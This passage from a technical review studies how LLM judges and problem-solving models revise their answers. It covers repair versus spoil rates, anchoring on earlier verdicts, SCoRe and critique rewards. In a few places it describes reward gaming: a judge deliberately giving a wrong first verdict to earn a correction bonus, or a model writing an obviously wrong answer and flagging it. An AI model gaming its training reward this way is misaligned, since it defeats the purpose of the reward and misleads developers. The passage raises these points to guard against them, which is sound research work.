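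A high repair rate means little without the spoil rate. If the 70% judge judged every case again from scratch, it would repair 70% of its errors, spoil 30% of its correct verdicts and still be right 70% of the time. If a pairwise judge reversed its verdicts at random, the two rates would be equal, and any judge that had been right more than half the time would become less accurate.

Zhang asked 29 open models, none of them working as judges, to reconsider their own answers, and measured how often they corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones. The test closest to pairwise judging is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Reconsidering lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on the school math problems of GSM8K. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong BoolQ answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by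 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right. When told more forcefully to switch answers, models spoiled more answers than they corrected.

Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) are more encouraging. On three difficult sets of questions, one correction method led the model to fix 41% of its wrong answers and change 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With another method, the rates were 47% and 4.5%. At those rates, the first method would improve a model's accuracy if fewer than about 84% of its first answers were right, and the second would if fewer than about 91% were.

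### How strongly an earlier verdict holds

When a judge reconsiders, its first verdict is usually still in the text it is reading. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how much an earlier evaluation influences a new one. They used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. A person had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them.

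GPT-4.1 judged those 222 messages again. With no record of the earlier evaluation, it was right on 21.6%. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, the attempt number and a note that this was a revision, it was right on 11.3% and repeated the classifier's label 82% of the time, up from 66%. The revision note alone did not lower accuracy (23.0%), so the label probably caused most of the drop.

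The researchers also took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the label, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%). A warning to disregard earlier evaluations reduced this to 4.3%. These figures resemble the two rates but don't measure them directly, because the label came from another model and a judge might be more or less likely to change its own verdict.

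Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect. On the 222 messages, it raised accuracy to 36.9% without the label and 22.5% with it, so the judge still made about two fifths fewer corrections when the label was present. In a separate experiment, eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when the prompt included a randomly chosen low score presented as coming from an earlier evaluation. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Step-by-step reasoning, tested on only one text, increased GPT-4.1's drop from 0.43 to 0.63.

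The answer under evaluation can bias a judge in the same way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model to write answers to school mathematics problems that a judge, Qwen3-4B, would accept. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute each answer independently and reject it if uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, although the other model's answer was visible both times. The judge could solve 93% of these problems when it saw no answer, so it could have caught nearly all the errors.

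This fix prevents a mistaken first impression but doesn't teach the judge to revise one. It also depends on how good the judge's own answer is. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge overrate programs even more. The fix requires answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most matters of preference.

Newer models may be harder to mislead. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight models as judges in court cases where a lawyer's submission contained a planted error. The error appeared in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, although the models may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record. They openly corrected the error in 9% of rulings, or 25% when the prompt said they had a duty to do so. A judge can evidently avoid a mistake without writing a correction, so counting words like "wait"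 or "actually" in its trace would underestimate how many errors it avoids.

### Why an outcome reward may not teach a second look

The judge in the worked example is rewarded 72% of the time if it reconsiders its verdicts and 70% of the time if it repeats them. This small difference is a weak incentive to learn a difficult skill. Early in training, reconsidering may even reduce the reward, because an untrained model often changes more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

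Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, made this diagnosis for models that solve problems. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics questions, then told it that there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. They also trained versions of the model to imitate successful corrections. Their paper gives repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems, which the table converts into the two rates:

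| Training | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Repair rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

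The untrained model would have scored 11 points higher by repeating its first answer. Training with an outcome reward would therefore first teach it to stop changing its answers. After that, no rollout would contain a correction for the algorithm to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse, and found that both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning were prone to it. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, a model whose second attempt never changed whether the answer was right.

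Their method, SCoRe, trains in two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while holding the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write, so that the model can't simply improve its first answer and copy it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

SCoRe adds α to the reward when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, subtracts α when it spoils a right one, and adds nothing when correctness doesn't change. Before training, the model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between the first and second attempts. After training, it rose about 4.4 points, so most of the 15.6-point improvement came from eliminating the loss.

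More precise credit would not prevent this collapse by itself. In the worked example, the prefix value is 0.90 after a correct first verdict and 0.30 after a wrong one. The next table shows how much credit the text of the second look gets when the whole trace shares one number and when credit comes from prefix values. Neither figure is divided by the standard deviation.

| First verdict | Final verdict | Share of rollouts | Shared credit | Credit for the second look |
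|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 9% | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 21% | −0.72 | −0.30 |
| Right | Right | 63% | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Right | Wrong | 7% | −0.72 | −0.90 |

Correcting a wrong first verdict earns two and a half times as much credit with prefix values as without them. But whether the first verdict was right or wrong, a right final verdict scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one under both schemes, so the average update is the same, as Pang and Wang's proof implies. Prefix values reduce the variance of the credit from 0.20 to 0.13. This could help a judge learn sooner from the few corrections it makes, but it gives a judge that never revises its verdicts nothing new to learn from.

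SCoRe's bonus instead makes the second attempt count for more. A developer who used it for a judge would need to exclude the first verdict's tokens from the bonus. Otherwise, the judge could learn to give a wrong verdict first so that correcting it earns the bonus.

### What has followed SCoRe

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe's first stage collapsed on small models. The penalty for drifting from the original first attempt grew out of control and the reward fell to zero, perhaps because the models were initially too poor at correcting themselves.

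*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared SCoRe with GRPO on mathematics, programming and science. Given 24 attempts at each problem, models trained with SCoRe solved more problems than those trained with GRPO (78.7% against 77.8% for Qwen3-8B, and 82.7% against 78.0% for Olmo-3-7B). On new problems, without revision, they did slightly worse (60.7% against 63.1% for Qwen, and 59.3% against 60.4% for Olmo). Practice at revising may have made their first answers worse.

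*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) most directly tests whether such training teaches a model when to change its mind. A model answers a question, reads another model's argument for a different answer, then gives a final answer. The untrained Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer only 53% of the time when it started right and its challenger was wrong, and 84% of the time when it started wrong and its challenger was right. For Gemma-2 9B the figures were 25% and 93%. Both models often gave in, whether or not the challenger was right. After training with SCoRe, they answered more questions correctly at first but gave up correct answers about as often as before.

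Abbasloo and Cheng's own method has the model argue against its answer in a separate context, rule on whether the opposing answer is correct, and then answer again. The opposing argument gets no reward. The rest is scored as follows, leaving out formatting and a doubled reward for cases where both earlier answers are wrong:

reward = 1 if the first answer is right + 0.4 if the ruling is right + 1 if the final answer is right − 0.5 for giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid challenge

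A model that is right scores 2.4 if it keeps its answer when challenged and 0.5 if it gives in. A model that is wrong scores 1.4 if it accepts a valid challenge and −0.5 if it refuses. The difference is 1.9 in both cases, so the reward favors neither keeping an answer nor changing it. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, the reward is also higher for being right throughout than for accepting a correction.

Against 11 leading models as challengers, Qwen trained this way gave up correct answers 25 percentage points less often than models trained on the same data by other methods. For Gemma the difference was 36 points. The ruling resembles pointwise judging, since the model reads an answer and decides whether it is correct, but these models are solving problems with checkable answers. The method changes what the model practises and what it is rewarded for. It does not divide the reward more finely, because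 the first answer, ruling and final answer share one advantage.

### Rewarding the second look separately

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, trained a judge to examine answers twice, using a method called Branch-and-Rethink. In the first turn, the judge picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. Both turns get the same reward, which depends on the verdict and the format.

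They trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried several variations. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks for judges:

| Version | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Two turns, without choosing criteria | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| All instructions in a single turn | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Additional reward for the first turn | 77.2 | 79.9 |

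The second turn adds about 2.5 points to the first, but a judge that does everything in one turn comes within a point of the full method. Jiao and colleagues report neither the repair rate nor the spoil rate. Since the first turn ends without a verdict, the second may be correcting mistakes or just letting the judge reason for longer.

The last row comes closest to testing finer credit in a two-turn judge. To measure the first turn's contribution, Jiao and colleagues compared the judge's reward with and without that turn, much as AdaGuard compares verdicts with and without reasoning. Using this difference as an additional reward lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for the smaller judge and 4.3 for the larger one, and nearly doubled the computation. They attribute the drop to the signal being infrequent and erratic.

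Two single verdicts often differ by chance alone, as in AdaGuard, so averaging over many verdicts might have given a better result. The experiment therefore shows the risk of noisy credit more than it shows whether accurate credit would help.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) separates the credit more cleanly, though for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems. After each step, the model writes a short critique and marks the step correct or incorrect. It first imitates about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then uses one reward for a correct final answer and another for correctly judging that answer in the last critique.

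The reward for the answer applies to every token, because critiques can influence later steps. The reward for the critique applies only to critique tokens, and it is scaled up because they make up a small share of the text. If the critique reward also applied to the solution tokens, the model could easily earn it by writing an obviously wrong answer and marking it as wrong.

The researchers then checked how well the model judged its own final answers:

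| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 95.7 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 89.8 | 42.6 |

The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the model flagged, but it also raised the share of right answers that it rejected from 4.3% to 10.2%. Noticing more errors did not make the trained model better at solving problems. Its accuracy was 48.4% when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when it didn't.

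A pairwise judge could make more use of such critiques, because if it decides that one verdict is wrong, the other must be right. If it reversed every verdict it flagged, its repair rate would be the share of wrong verdicts it flagged, and its spoil rate would be the share of right verdicts it flagged. With the mathematics model's figures, a judge that starts at 70% accuracy would reach 75.6% with the critique reward and 73.4% without it. A judge that starts at 85% would fall to 82.7% with the reward and 84.5% without it. The critique reward would help only judges whose first verdicts are right less than about 78% of the time.

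Xu and colleagues did not compare giving the critique reward to only some tokens with giving it to every token, so the benefit of restricting it is unknown. They also tried turning the judgments of individual steps into extra rewards for the reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%, and they concluded there was no robust gain.

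Training on corrections of single steps gives the model even more localized feedback. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* does this in two stages, again for mathematics. The first stage teaches the model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one, and the second trains it to correct planted wrong steps. The two stages together raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across seven models and four benchmarks, compared with 1.4 for the first stage alone. But the second stage added 8,416 training examples and four more passes over the data, so some of the extra 0.9 points may come from more training.

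The first stage also seems to be necessary. When the researchers skipped it for one 7-billion-parameter model, the model scored 53.1% on the MATH benchmark, slightly below its 53.9% before any of this training. Training a model to fix steps may help little if it can't yet tell which steps are wrong.

A comparison with two earlier methods shows the danger of measuring only the errors a model catches. All three start from Llama-3.1-8B:

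| Training | Wrong steps flagged | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 50.4 | 86.2 |
| LEMMA | 49.9 | 48.5 | 83.3 |
| S²R | 54.6 | 48.7 | 84.4 |
| Step-level correction | 33.2 | 51.0 | 86.7 |

LEMMA and S²R caught far more errors but left the model less accurate than it was before training. A high spoil rate would explain this. The researchers suspect that these methods taught the model to correct itself too readily, but they do not report how often each model "corrected" a step that was right.

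### No controlled test on judges

To show that better attribution makes judges correct themselves more reliably, an experiment would have to measure both rates, keep data and computation equal, and change only how the reward is divided. No published study of an LLM judge appears to meet all three conditions. The training studies above compare as follows:

| Study | Trains a judge | Measures both rates | Equal data and computation | Changes attribution alone |
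|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | No | Yes | No | No |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | No | Yes, under challenge | Data only | No |
| Branch-and-Rethink, additional reward | Yes | No | Data only | No |
| Stepwise Think-Critique | No | For flagging errors, not fixing them | Data only | No |
| Step-level correction | No | No | No | No |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues came close to measuring self-correction when they counted the verdicts that reasoning fixed and broke in AdaGuard, but they compared separate verdicts with and without reasoning rather than a first verdict and its revision. Hong and colleagues came closer to changing attribution alone by training judges on the same rationales with and without a mask, but they did not measure self-correction.

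The missing experiment looks feasible. A developer could train two copies of a judge on the same labelled pairs, rewarding only the final verdict. One copy would get uniform credit, and the other would get credit based on prefix values. Estimating those values takes extra continuations, so the first copy should get enough additional rollouts to match the second's computation.

To measure the two rates, the developer would need each judge's verdict partway through its trace. Making the judge write that verdict in the trace could anchor the rest of its reasoning, as in the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Copying the unfinished trace, forcing a verdict from the copy, and letting the original continue without it would be safer.

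For judges that start at 70% accuracy, a test set of about 600 pairs would be enough to detect a rise in the repair rate from 30% to 40% at two standard errors. Detecting a fall in the spoil rate from 10% to 7% would take about 1,000 pairs.
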